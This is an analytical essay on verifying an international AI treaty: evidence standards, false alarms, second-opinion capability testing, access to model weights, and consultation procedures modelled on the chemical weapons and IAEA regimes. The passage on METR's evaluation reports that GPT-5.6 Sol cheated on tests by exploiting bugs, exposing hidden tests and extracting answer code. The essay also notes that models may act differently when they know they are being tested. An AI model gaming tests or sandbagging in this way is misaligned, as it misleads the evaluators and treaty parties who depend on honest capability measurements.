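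The article also protects employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report credible information about a violation in good faith. States may not let anyone dismiss, prosecute or threaten them or their families, and non-disclosure agreements don't apply to what they report. The treaty body runs confidential channels for reports, and the parties offer asylum. A government that is hiding a data centre is unlikely to respect the ban on retaliation, so asylum is probably the protection that matters. Scher and colleagues cite a 1949 American law that let up to a hundred defectors a year settle in the United States with their immediate families. But a person who needs asylum has a reason to exaggerate, so State A would want to check the story against other evidence.

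### False alarms

How much State A should trust a warning sign depends on what share of undeclared models exceed the threshold. Suppose State A is watching 100 undeclared foreign models, 5 of which exceed the threshold, and its warning sign, perhaps a sudden large purchase of chips, flags 80% of the models above the threshold and 10% of the rest. On average, it will flag 4 of the 5 models above the threshold and 9.5 of the other 95, so only 4 of the 13.5 flags, or about 30%, will be correct.

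This figure is low, even though the indicator is right about nine times in ten overall, because far more models are below the threshold than above it, and a small error rate among them produces many false flags. If only 1 of the 100 models were above the threshold, about 7% of the flags would be right. The absence of a flag is more informative. When 5 in 100 models are above the threshold, only about 1% of the unflagged models are.

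A second indicator helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, both indicators would flag an average of 3.2 of the 5 models above the threshold and 0.95 of the others, so about 77% of the double flags would be right. But if State A required both flags, it would miss an average of 1.8 of the 5 models, compared with 1 when using a single indicator. Real indicators are also seldom independent. A large cloud data centre that runs no training will still buy many chips, use a lot of power and give off heat, so these three signs together may provide little more evidence of training than one of them alone.

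Nobody has published error rates for such indicators, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure them before some violations are confirmed. A treaty body could run exercises in which some states hide test clusters and others look for them, but a state that was really cheating would probably try harder to hide its clusters.

### The standard for opening a case

The draft by Scher and colleagues allows states to conduct a challenge inspection upon "credible information about dangerous AI activities". This is a low standard, which one engineer's account or a power line to a building with no obvious use might meet. A stricter treaty could require evidence that a violation is more likely than not. In the example above, a double flag would meet that standard but a single flag would not. The treaty could also require two different kinds of evidence, such as a witness and a satellite picture,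 so that three pieces of evidence of the same kind would not be enough to open a case.

A strict standard protects State B from harassment, but it works badly for a model that its developer uses only internally. State A can gather less evidence when State B reveals less, so the states that hide the most would be the hardest to question. The standard could instead depend on what State A is asking for. A 30% chance of a violation is enough to justify sending a letter, but not shutting down a data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest something like this for ambiguous findings. The verifying side could first request clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, and only later demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause of some chips. A treaty could also let certain events open a case automatically, such as chips missing from a declared site, so that no state has to make the accusation.

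A low bar for questions invites abuse. State A could send many questions to learn about State B's industry, and each honest answer would reveal something. The treaty could require the asking state to name a site, a model or a period in each question and to give the grounds for its suspicion. It could also bar states from repeating a question without new evidence.

The same rule is a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof. State B can't prove that it has no undeclared model anywhere, but it can show that a particular building is a working smelter, or produce the logs for a particular group of chips. So State A should first have to point to something specific, and State B should then have to explain it. Whether a refusal to explain counts as evidence of guilt needs a separate rule.

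In State A and State B's treaty, the burden of proof moves to State B once M's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. But the range of estimates for an undisclosed model can easily span a factor of ten, so the treaty must also specify how sure State A has to be. If only the upper end of the range had to exceed the threshold, State A could trigger the presumption simply because it had too little information to narrow the range. It would be fairer to require a central estimate above 10^25 FLOP and to let State B rebut the presumption with logs that the treaty body can check.

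### Evidence that a state won't show

State A may have good evidence and be unwilling to use it. Commercial satellite pictures are easy to share, but State B could learn from an intercepted message which of its channels is unsafe, and a detailed account of a meeting may reveal which attendee was the source. The United States had this problem with the 9M729 missile, when Russia kept asking how the Americans had detected it.

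States have sometimes shared intelligence with international inspectors. Scher and colleagues note that governments gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, satellite pictures and documents about Iran's undeclared enrichment, and that intelligence also led the agency to require a special inspection in North Korea. Their draft creates a division to receive such material and keep it confidential. They also describe a common rule among intelligence services that whoever receives a secret may not pass it on without the original owner's permission.

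Another part of Article X seems to undercut this, because it requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives that is relevant to compliance, without filtering. Read literally, if the United States gave the body an intercept about a hidden Chinese data centre, the body would have to hand it to China. Intelligence services would then hold back their best evidence in the cases that matter most, and a Chinese or American engineer would have good reason to doubt that a report would stay confidential. Letting the body withhold evidence from the state under suspicion would solve part of the problem, but that state would then have to answer a charge without seeing all the evidence.

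Often State A could avoid the choice by using its secret intelligence only to decide where to look. If an agent reports a hidden cluster, State A can search old commercial pictures of the site for new cooling equipment and include those pictures in its request. This protects the agent and gives State B an accusation it can answer. It doesn't work for a small cluster inside an ordinary data centre, where there may be nothing to photograph.

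### Whether better monitoring would help

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that trying to solve these problems with better monitoring could make agreement harder. He imagines a treaty under which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance, and asks what an inspector would need to see to check a run. Data on chips, connections and workloads would help show whether the run stayed under the limit, but could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computers, which sites do military work and how a leading company organises its training.

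Better analysis makes both uses more powerful. A series of harmless-looking reports, combined with power records and job advertisements, might reveal when a company will finish its next model. State B also has to worry about what State A's future AI systems could extract from data it hands over today, so it will hand over less, leaving State A with more doubt. Politicians in State A who dislike the treaty can use that doubt to demand more access, which makes State B more afraid of spying. Daley thinks this cycle could leave less room for a deal even as the monitoring technology improves.

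In the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each government's number reflected a political choice about how much doubt it could accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Setting the standard for opening an AI case would be the same kind of political choice, which calculations of false-alarm rates can inform but not settle.

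Daley describes how such a cycle could work but doesn't measure how strong it would be. The United States and the Soviet Union later agreed to intrusive inspections under the INF Treaty and START I, so fear of spying doesn't always prevent agreement. His argument also applies more to monitoring that needs State B's consent than to satellites and spies, which State A uses without asking. If anything, State B has a reason to prefer cooperative monitoring with agreed limits, since State A will be watching anyway.

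States may also be able to reveal less during verification. Harack and colleagues think that special hardware in data centres, together with a data centre that both sides have checked, could within a few years let states verify compliance with rules about computations without exposing the underlying secrets. Daley wants monitoring systems that separate findings about compliance from all other information, and that let the inspected state confirm what information left the building. He mentions recent work that reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but says it is still a guess whether this would work against a hostile government.

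State A could keep its questions narrow. It might ask only whether the 5,000 chips at one site did more than 10^25 operations between two dates. State B could answer yes or no through equipment that both sides trust, which would reveal far less than the full logs. But if State A could keep asking with slightly different dates, it could work out most of the company's training schedule, so the treaty would have to limit the number of questions as well as their scope.

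## Second-opinion testing

Chip logs can show how much compute State B used, but whether its treaty with State A covers M depends on the test score. Suppose State B admits that M exists, has a laboratory run the sealed tasks on it, and reports a score below 100. If State A doesn't believe the score, it can ask for second-opinion testing, a repeat evaluation by a different body.

A second team could run the same tasks with the same prompts, tools and computing budget. This would catch mistakes, flukes and invented results. But if State B's testers got a low score because they made little effort, a team that copies their method will get a low score too.

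Alternatively, State A's own laboratory could test M in whatever way it thinks best. It would have equally strong reasons to look for abilities that State B's testers missed and to count a doubtful success as a real one. Other governments would find it easier to trust a laboratory with ties to neither state, though it may try less hard than State A's and will know less about M than State B does. The treaty has to specify the kind of test. Otherwise, State B could offer a repeat of its own weak test and claim to have cooperated fully.

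### How chemical inspectors use two laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for second opinions. When inspectors want a sample, staff of the inspected state or site normally take it while the inspectors watch. The inspectors analyse it on site if they can. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires at least two laboratories to analyse any sample they send elsewhere, so nobody has to accuse the first laboratory of a mistake to get a second result.

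The head of the secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) certifies the outside laboratories, oversees the standardisation of their equipment and methods, and chooses which ones will work on a case. The final report must describe how each laboratory did the analysis. The inspected state may keep part of every sample so it can check the results itself. The OPCW prepares eight portions of a sample, according to its *Sampling and Analysis LAB*: one for the inspected state, two for inspectors to use on site, and five held in reserve for outside laboratories.

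The annex's sampling rules require certification but don't mention proficiency tests, which the OPCW runs separately. In these tests, laboratories have to identify chemicals in samples whose contents the organisers already know.

Much of this would work for AI models. Copies of M are identical, and a digital fingerprint can confirm this, so the laboratories would never run short of material to test. The treaty could make two tests routine. A proficiency test is harder to design. The treaty body could give each laboratory a reference model that a well-funded team has already gotten to complete 120 of the 200 tasks, and certify the laboratories that get it to complete at least 115. But 120 is only the best score anyone has found so far, and a laboratory that is good at testing one company's models may be worse with another's.

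### Why two good laboratories can disagree

Two competent laboratories should usually agree on whether a sample contains a detectable amount of nerve agent. A model's score, however, depends on how testers elicit its capabilities, and recent tests show that the effect can be large.

In June 2026 METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. The model exploited bugs in the test or used methods that the task ruled out. On one task its early submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

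METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. The estimate rises to 71 hours if METR leaves out the cheating attempts, and to more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. A treaty with a 24-hour threshold would therefore exclude the model under METR's usual rule but cover it under either of the others, even though the attempts are the same. The 95% confidence intervals are also wide, at 5 to 40 hours with cheating counted as failure and 13 to 11,400 hours with the cheating attempts left out. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

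A treaty would need its own rule for scoring a model that cheats on a test. The model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate it. Finding an exploit is also a skill, and may be the one that worries governments most if the treaty is about cyberattacks. But if every exploit counts as a success, the score partly reflects flaws in the test. It would be better to fix the bug and run the task again. The model may then find another bug, so the treaty would still need a default scoring rule for the remaining cases.

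Test results also depend on the software around the model, which testers call a harness. It presents the task, carries out the model's actions, and determines how much of its earlier work the model can see. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two main harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The alternative harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the alternative.

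Astra's scores also depended on how much reasoning the testers told it to do. At the "low" setting it scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the alternative, so the choice of harness alone would determine whether it passed a 50% threshold. With the standard harness and reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2%, about twice its score at "low". Testers can't assume that a higher setting always gives a higher score, so they have to try several. This is affordable, since testing all twelve combinations of harness and setting cost about $360,000 by ARC Prize's figures.

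ARC Prize will publish both kinds of score because the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the alternative measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. But a coverage decision requires a single answer. If the treaty concerns what State B's own staff could do with M, the test should include whatever features those staff have.

The developer may be the only one who knows which features matter. In July, before ARC Prize tested Astra, OpenAI objected to the harness that ARC Prize was then using. That harness discarded a model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning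 and summarised old messages instead, as it does in its own products.

OpenAI spoke up because it wanted a higher score. In a coverage dispute, State B's company would want a lower one, so it would have a reason to withhold the settings that give M its highest scores. The treaty could require the company to disclose the settings it uses itself. It could also let State A cite any higher scores the company has advertised to customers.

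A model may also perform differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

### Two results for Model M

Suppose the treaty body has certified one laboratory in each country to hold the sealed tasks, and both laboratories have tested the same copy of M. State B's laboratory finds that M solves 92 of the 200 tasks (46%), while State A's finds that it solves 112 (56%).

The standard error of a proportion p measured on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). For State B's result this is √(0.46 × 0.54/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so State B's interval runs from about 39% to 53%, and State A's from about 49% to 63%. Both intervals include the 50% threshold, so neither result settles whether M is above it.

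The gap between them is probably not just luck. The difference of 10 points has a standard error of about 5, so chance would produce a gap at least this large only about 4% of the time. Even that figure is probably too high, because the formula assumes that each laboratory drew a fresh random sample of tasks, when both used the same 200. Suppose M has an even chance of passing each of 40 tasks and always gets the same result on the other 160. The standard deviation of its score is then √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3 tasks. The 10-point gap, or 20 tasks, would be more than four times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs.

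On this assumption the confidence intervals should also be narrower, because the treaty defines coverage by these particular 200 tasks, so only the variation between runs matters. State B's interval would be about 86 to 98 tasks and State A's about 106 to 118. The two laboratories would reach clear but conflicting answers, and repeating both tests many times would only make the conflict clearer.

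The laboratories would learn more by comparing their records task by task. They might find that M cheated on 20 tasks, and that State A's laboratory counted these as successes while State B's counted them as failures. Or they might find that they allowed different numbers of attempts. Suppose M reliably solves 84 tasks and has a 20% chance on each of another 40. With one attempt per task, it solves 84 + 8 = 92 on average. With five attempts, its chance of solving each of the harder tasks at least once is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, so it solves about 111 on average. In that case both laboratories did their work correctly, and the states disagree about whether a model is "able to solve" a task that it usually fails. Further testing can't settle that disagreement, because it is about the treaty's wording.

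### Which result should count

If the records don't explain why the two results differ, the treaty needs a rule for deciding between them. The table applies four possible rules to M.

| Rule | Outcome for M | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two scores | 102 tasks, so covered | State B can lower the average by testing badly |
| Use the highest credible score | Covered if State A's 112 is credible | More tests give more chances of a lucky score |
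| Ask a third laboratory | Depends on the third score | The third laboratory's methods decide the case |
| Treat 45–55% as covered | Covered even on State B's score | Disputes move to the 45% line |

Averaging rewards poor testing, though it looks fair. If State B's laboratory had put in a little less effort and found a score of 87, the average would be 99.5 and M would fall outside the treaty. State A's laboratory can't raise its score so easily, because it has to show M solving more tasks.

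Using the highest score suits a threshold based on what a model can do, because prompting can hide an ability but can't create one. However, the highest of several scores is biased upwards. Suppose M's true average is 94. If its score has a standard deviation of 7, M has a 22% chance of reaching 100 in one test and a 71% chance of doing so at least once in five. With a standard deviation of 3, the chances are about 4% and 19%. The rule should therefore use the average of several runs with the best setup, rather than the highest single score.

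The treaty would also need to define "credible". A credible result should exclude any tasks that M or its testers had seen beforehand, and treat cheating as the treaty specifies. The treaty would have to limit how much further training testers can do, because enough of it could give M abilities it didn't have. A limit of 1% of the compute originally used to train M might be a reasonable starting point, though any such figure is somewhat arbitrary.

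A third laboratory would effectively decide the case alone. One existing score is below 100 and the other is above it, so the median of three scores will be at least 100 only if the new one is. The new score could also be wrong. If M's true average is 102 and the standard deviation is 7, a single test will put M below 100 about 36% of the time. If the laboratory uses a simple standard harness, it will tend to agree with whichever side made less effort.

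The neutral third laboratory would be more useful for checking State A's result. State A's laboratory would hand over its prompts, tools and records, and the third laboratory would try to reproduce the 112. If it came close, State B could hardly keep claiming that M can't do the tasks. The best rule is probably that the highest score counts once a neutral laboratory has reproduced it.

A grey zone could make this work unnecessary in some cases. If the treaty treated every model between 45% and 55% as covered, M would be covered on State B's own figure of 46%. But this is the same as lowering the threshold to 45%. It would cover some models that really are below 50%, and states would next argue about a model that scores 88 in one laboratory and 93 in the other. A grey zone makes more sense if it carries lighter duties, such as monitoring without any limit on further training, because it then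 matters less which side of either boundary a model falls on.

When the evidence remains divided, the burden of proof decides the outcome. Two conflicting results don't rebut the presumption that applies above 10^25 FLOP, so M would be covered if its training took more than that. If it took less, State A hasn't proved its case. Since the states also disagree about M's training compute, the dispute over the test could depend on the chip logs.

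### How governments test foreign models now

National institutes already test other countries' models, mainly those with published weights. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. It concluded that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*).

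In April 2026 CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine sets of tasks covering cyber skills, programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It ran the model on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's score on a public science test. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old, but CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

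CAISI's findings agreed with DeepSeek's when it repeated DeepSeek's test, but not when it chose the tests itself. On the public science test, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. One possible reason for the wider gap is that developers can train on public questions or similar ones. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which V4 Pro did worst.

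The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, however, suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It compared CAISI's finding that the gap between American and Chinese models is widening with an index from the company Artificial Analysis that shows a fairly steady gap. The two use different tests, so the discrepancy doesn't prove that CAISI is biased, but State B would surely make the same complaint about State A's laboratory. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have replied publicly.

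The Chinese company Z.ai had placed the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two models from the American company Anthropic. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming test. It also found that the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a short prompt from Z.ai with instructions for formatting its answer. An effect of that size could raise a model's score from 96 tasks to more than 100.

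To measure the most the American models in the same report could do, CAISI switched off the outer filters that block dangerous requests. It left in place the refusals that developers had trained into each model. Testers in a coverage dispute should ask for a version of M without the filters or the trained refusals, since they could otherwise mistake a refusal for an inability.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only on cyber skills. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the two models perform about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 was comparable to Opus 4.6. CAISI, using different tests, also found GLM-5.2's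 cyber skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6.

This agreement between two national laboratories is encouraging, but they aren't fully independent. They work for allied governments, and CAISI ran some of its tests with Inspect, a software tool AISI developed. Two laboratories can also agree because both have missed the same abilities, and AISI says it made no special effort at elicitation and probably underestimated the open models slightly.

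UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model's release and before the planned publication of its weights. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, they found that K3 was well behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks but ahead of GLM-5.2. A joint test avoids conflicting scores but loses the check that a separate second test would provide.

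Several governments have also practised testing together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024. AISI (2026) lists ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, but not China. In the first exercise, in November 2024, members ran a model on two testing platforms and discussed how differences in method affected the results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as the network was then called. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third covered AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools, and looked at fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations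 across domains* (2025).

These exercises were meant to improve testing methods, and nobody had to accept a ruling about their own model. Certified treaty laboratories would need similar practice before their first real dispute, preferably with both the United States and China taking part.

### Getting access to the model

If M's weights are private, unlike those of the DeepSeek and Z.ai models, State B has to agree to some form of access.

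Testers can test M most thoroughly if they have its weights, because they can then remove refusals, train it further and use any harness. But State B can never be sure that they have deleted every copy, and a stolen copy of M would be worth far more to State A than the outcome of the dispute. State B is therefore unlikely to give the weights to State A's laboratory on any terms. It might give them to a neutral laboratory if it believed that State A couldn't break in.

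At a neutral site, State B would bring the weights, the treaty body would bring the sealed tasks, and only the score and an agreed report would leave the building. This protects both secrets, since the testers don't take M away and State B doesn't get the tasks. One server could be enough. A model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, takes up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and a server with eight H200 chips has about 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so it could run the model offline. Thousands of attempts might take a while without more servers. Both states would want to inspect the equipment first, and State B would want to watch the staff erase or destroy the storage afterwards.

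With remote testing, M stays on State B's computers and the testers send it tasks over a connection. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw reasoning. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A treaty laboratory would need the right to report its score without State B's approval.

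Remote testing also reveals the sealed tasks to State B. The treaty body could limit this exposure by using only 100 of the 200 tasks. By the earlier formula, this would widen the 95% interval for a score near 50% from about 7 points on each side to about 10. State B could also connect the testers to a weaker model. To prevent this, supervisors in the data centre would have to check the model file's fingerprint and confirm that the same file was answering, which would raise some of the same difficulties as an inspection.

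The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* comes closest to the neutral-site option. Under Article XIII, the treaty body may require tests of any model from declared training within the treaty's limits. Its officials choose the methods and run the tests, either at its facilities or at chip clusters it monitors. Member states may learn which tests the officials ran and receive a summary of the results, but they get no access to models they didn't train unless the owner agrees. The director-general may release more detail if doing so may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction.

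This would protect State B's secrets well, but it would leave State A dependent on a summary. *Article XIII* doesn't provide for a second laboratory, and its tests are meant to help decide whether the treaty's thresholds need changing. To adapt the tests for disputes, the drafters could have two teams of officials test the model separately and instruct one team to get the highest score it can. They could also let State A's experts suggest prompts and tools without seeing the model.

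A larger gap for cases like M's is that the article applies only to models from declared training. State B hasn't declared M, so the treaty would first need to specify who can order State B to produce M for testing.

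## Consultation and referral to an executive council

A treaty could give that power to its executive council. But State A would normally have to ask State B about M before the council ordered anything. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for this stage, and the draft by Scher and colleagues borrows from them but sets shorter deadlines.

### The clarification procedure

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, states should, whenever possible, first try to settle a doubt by asking each other directly. A state asked for clarification must, within 10 days, provide enough information to answer the doubt and explain how it resolves the matter. The requesting state keeps its right to ask for a challenge inspection.

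State A can also send its question about M through the council. The council has 24 hours to forward the question, the other state has 10 days to answer, and the council has another 24 hours to pass the answer on, so State A should hear back within about 12 days. The council also has to inform every other member of any such request.

If State A finds the answer inadequate, it can ask the council to obtain a better one. The council may then call on the director-general to set up a group of experts, drawn from the secretariat or, if it lacks suitable staff, from elsewhere. The experts examine the available information and report the facts. If State A is still dissatisfied, it can request a special session of the council. States involved in the dispute may take part even if they have no seat on the council, and it may recommend any measure it thinks appropriate.

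After 60 days without a resolution, or sooner if the matter is urgent, State A can ask for a special session of all the parties. One third of them must support the request, or 65 states in a treaty with 193 members. State B can also ask the council to clarify the situation in order to clear its own name. That might help if a false rumour about M were driving foreign customers away from State B's companies.

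Article IX sets deadlines only for the early steps, not for the experts' report or the special session. It also gives the experts no right to new evidence. They could compare State A's satellite pictures with any chip logs State B had supplied, but they couldn't run the sealed tasks on M unless State B agreed.

### The exchange over Alexei Navalny

States used the direct question in 2021, after the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. He fell ill on a flight within Russia on 20 August 2020 and reached a Berlin hospital two days later. German experts identified a nerve agent of the Novichok group, which Soviet chemists had developed (Quinn, 2021, *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*). A team from the OPCW then took its own samples, and laboratories in the Netherlands, France and Sweden confirmed the result. Bulgaria's delegate explained on behalf of 45 states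 that the team had no mandate to find out who had used the agent (OPCW, 2021).

On 5 October 2021 the 45 states put four questions to Russia, including what it had done to investigate and why it had not accepted the standard terms for an OPCW visit. Russia replied two days later with a note (OPCW, *Request for Circulation of a Document*, 2021) and 231 pages of enclosures. It also demanded that Germany, France and Sweden answer its own questions. Quinn describes the enclosures as mostly old official correspondence. Germany said they did not answer the 45 states' questions.

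Germany, France, Sweden and Britain sent Russia their replies on 18 October. France said Russia was responsible for investigating a crime on its own territory, and Sweden referred a question about the chemical's formula to Germany, according to Meduza's *Germany, UK, France and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning* (2021). Russia accepted that the replies had come on time but called them "bereft of substance" in a second *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2021). It asked much the same questions in a third request, dated 15 November. Russia had tried the procedure before, when it gave Germany ten days to hand over its information, according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*, and it had also called that answer unsatisfactory.

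Russia had the weaker case. Its doctors had treated Navalny first and could have taken samples, as Britain pointed out in the OPCW's *Statement by the Delegation of the United Kingdom* (2021), and five laboratories had found a substance similar to known Novichok agents. But Russia had some reason to complain that nobody would show it the formula, which it said the OPCW had removed from the published report at Germany's insistence. Russia also offered a joint examination of the samples at a laboratory in Saint Petersburg, on terms the OPCW didn't accept, so each side could accuse the other of blocking the test. State B could similarly offer to test M in its own laboratory, with its own harness, and blame State A for refusing.

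In November Britain sent its notes to the United Nations (UN, *Letter dated 18 November 2021*, 2021), and 55 states joined a further statement, ten fewer than the number needed for a special session of all the parties. Meier and Kelle (2021), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought Western governments had only bad options left.

The exchange put both positions on record but did little to establish who had poisoned Navalny. Article IX lets the requesting state judge whether an answer is adequate, and each side rejected the other's. The 231 pages of letters also give an inspector little to check. An AI treaty could do better with a standard form. State B would have to say whether the company has a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, report how many chip-hours a named site used between two dates, and supply the fingerprint of M's file. The secretariat would decide whether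 the form was complete. State B could still lie, but an inspector could later check the chip-hours figure.

### Five days instead of ten

Under Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, State A would send its concern to State B, the director-general and the council at the same time. State B would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and 5 days to provide clarification. If that didn't resolve the issue, State A could ask the council to help adjudicate it. The council would share any relevant information it had. It could also have the technical body gather more documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.

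Scher and colleagues shortened the convention's period from 10 days to 5 because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even 5 days may be too long. They hope states will wait for a ruling if it comes fast enough, instead of acting on their own against a suspected project.

By a rough calculation, 5,000 H100s running at half their rated speed do about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so they would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than five days. A state that began a banned run on the day it received the question could just about finish before its answer was due, and with a 10-day deadline it could finish two runs.

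The shorter deadline is harder on an honest state, though. In 5 days a government can probably find out whether a company has a particular model and collect its chip logs. It can't arrange a careful test in that time, and a score it gives in a hurry and corrects a week later will look like a lie. It would be fairer to demand answers about the model's existence and compute within 5 days and allow a few weeks for a score.

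The draft sets no deadline for the council to rule, so State A could receive State B's denial within 5 days and then wait indefinitely for a ruling.

### The Board of Governors and Iran

Scher and colleagues say they modelled their council on the Board of Governors of the IAEA. The Board has 35 member states, which act on reports from the agency's inspectors and can find a country in non-compliance by a majority of the votes cast. Unlike the members of the draft's council, they have no veto.

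The Board has twice found Iran in non-compliance. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. By November 2003 inspectors had reported that Iran had secretly enriched uranium and separated a small amount of plutonium. The Board formally found this to be non-compliance in September 2005. In February 2006, after Iran had resumed enrichment work, the Board referred it to the UN Security Council, with Russia and China voting in favour. The Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching and later imposed sanctions, but Iran kept enriching.

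The second finding came on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. This time the evidence included traces of uranium at undeclared sites, which Iran had failed for years to explain credibly. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran's foreign minister has since questioned whether the agency was giving political cover to such attacks, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. Israel must have planned an attack of that size well before the vote, so the finding can hardly have been the original cause, but it may have made the attack easier to justify.

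Inspectors then lost access to the main sites. Before the attacks, the agency had estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. The Board demanded an account of the uranium in November 2025. A second war began on 28 February 2026. That June, the agency told UN members that it could say nothing about the size or whereabouts of Iran's stockpile, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. The Board repeated its demand the same month, and on 9 September 2026 it voted to refer Iran to the Security Council again.

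Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* describes the new referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto any sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility".

The table compares five of the Board's votes with the stricter rule that the chemical weapons council uses for matters of substance, which requires a two-thirds majority of all members. On a board of 35, that would be 24 votes.

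| Vote on Iran | For | Against | Abstained | Majority of votes cast | Two thirds of all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Passes | Fails |
| Referral, February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | Passes | Passes |
| Finding, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Passes | Fails |
| Demand for information, June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Passes | Fails |
| Referral, September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Passes | Fails by one vote |

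Under the stricter rule, the Board would never have found Iran in non-compliance, although no more than three members voted against any of these resolutions. Abstaining is convenient for a state that doesn't want to offend either side, and when the rule counts all members, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

### Authority, speed and bargaining

Governments have good reasons to want a council to handle a case like M's. Its members can commit their states and put pressure on State B, which a group of scientists can't do. The council can meet within days if its members want to. It can also bargain, perhaps by accepting a promise from State B to stop training M, as the United States accepted a Soviet promise about the Backfire bomber.

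The Iranian case shows how much a council's authority depends on powerful states agreeing. The Board can't force a country to comply, so it passed the case to the Security Council, where any permanent member can block action. Russia and China supported the referral in 2006 and opposed the one in 2026. They may have judged each case on its merits, since by 2026 other states had bombed the sites in question. But their relations with the United States had also become much worse, which would explain the votes at least as well.

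Before the September vote, China, Russia and Iran argued that the agency had no legal basis for a referral and was politicising a technical question, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which cites Bloomberg. Iran also complained that the June resolution asked it to account for material at bombed sites but ignored the bombing. Countries that wanted to support Iran could use these arguments without having to defend its record on inspections. If State A had broken into State B's data centres to look for M, State B's supporters could likewise object to the break-in without having to defend State B's record.

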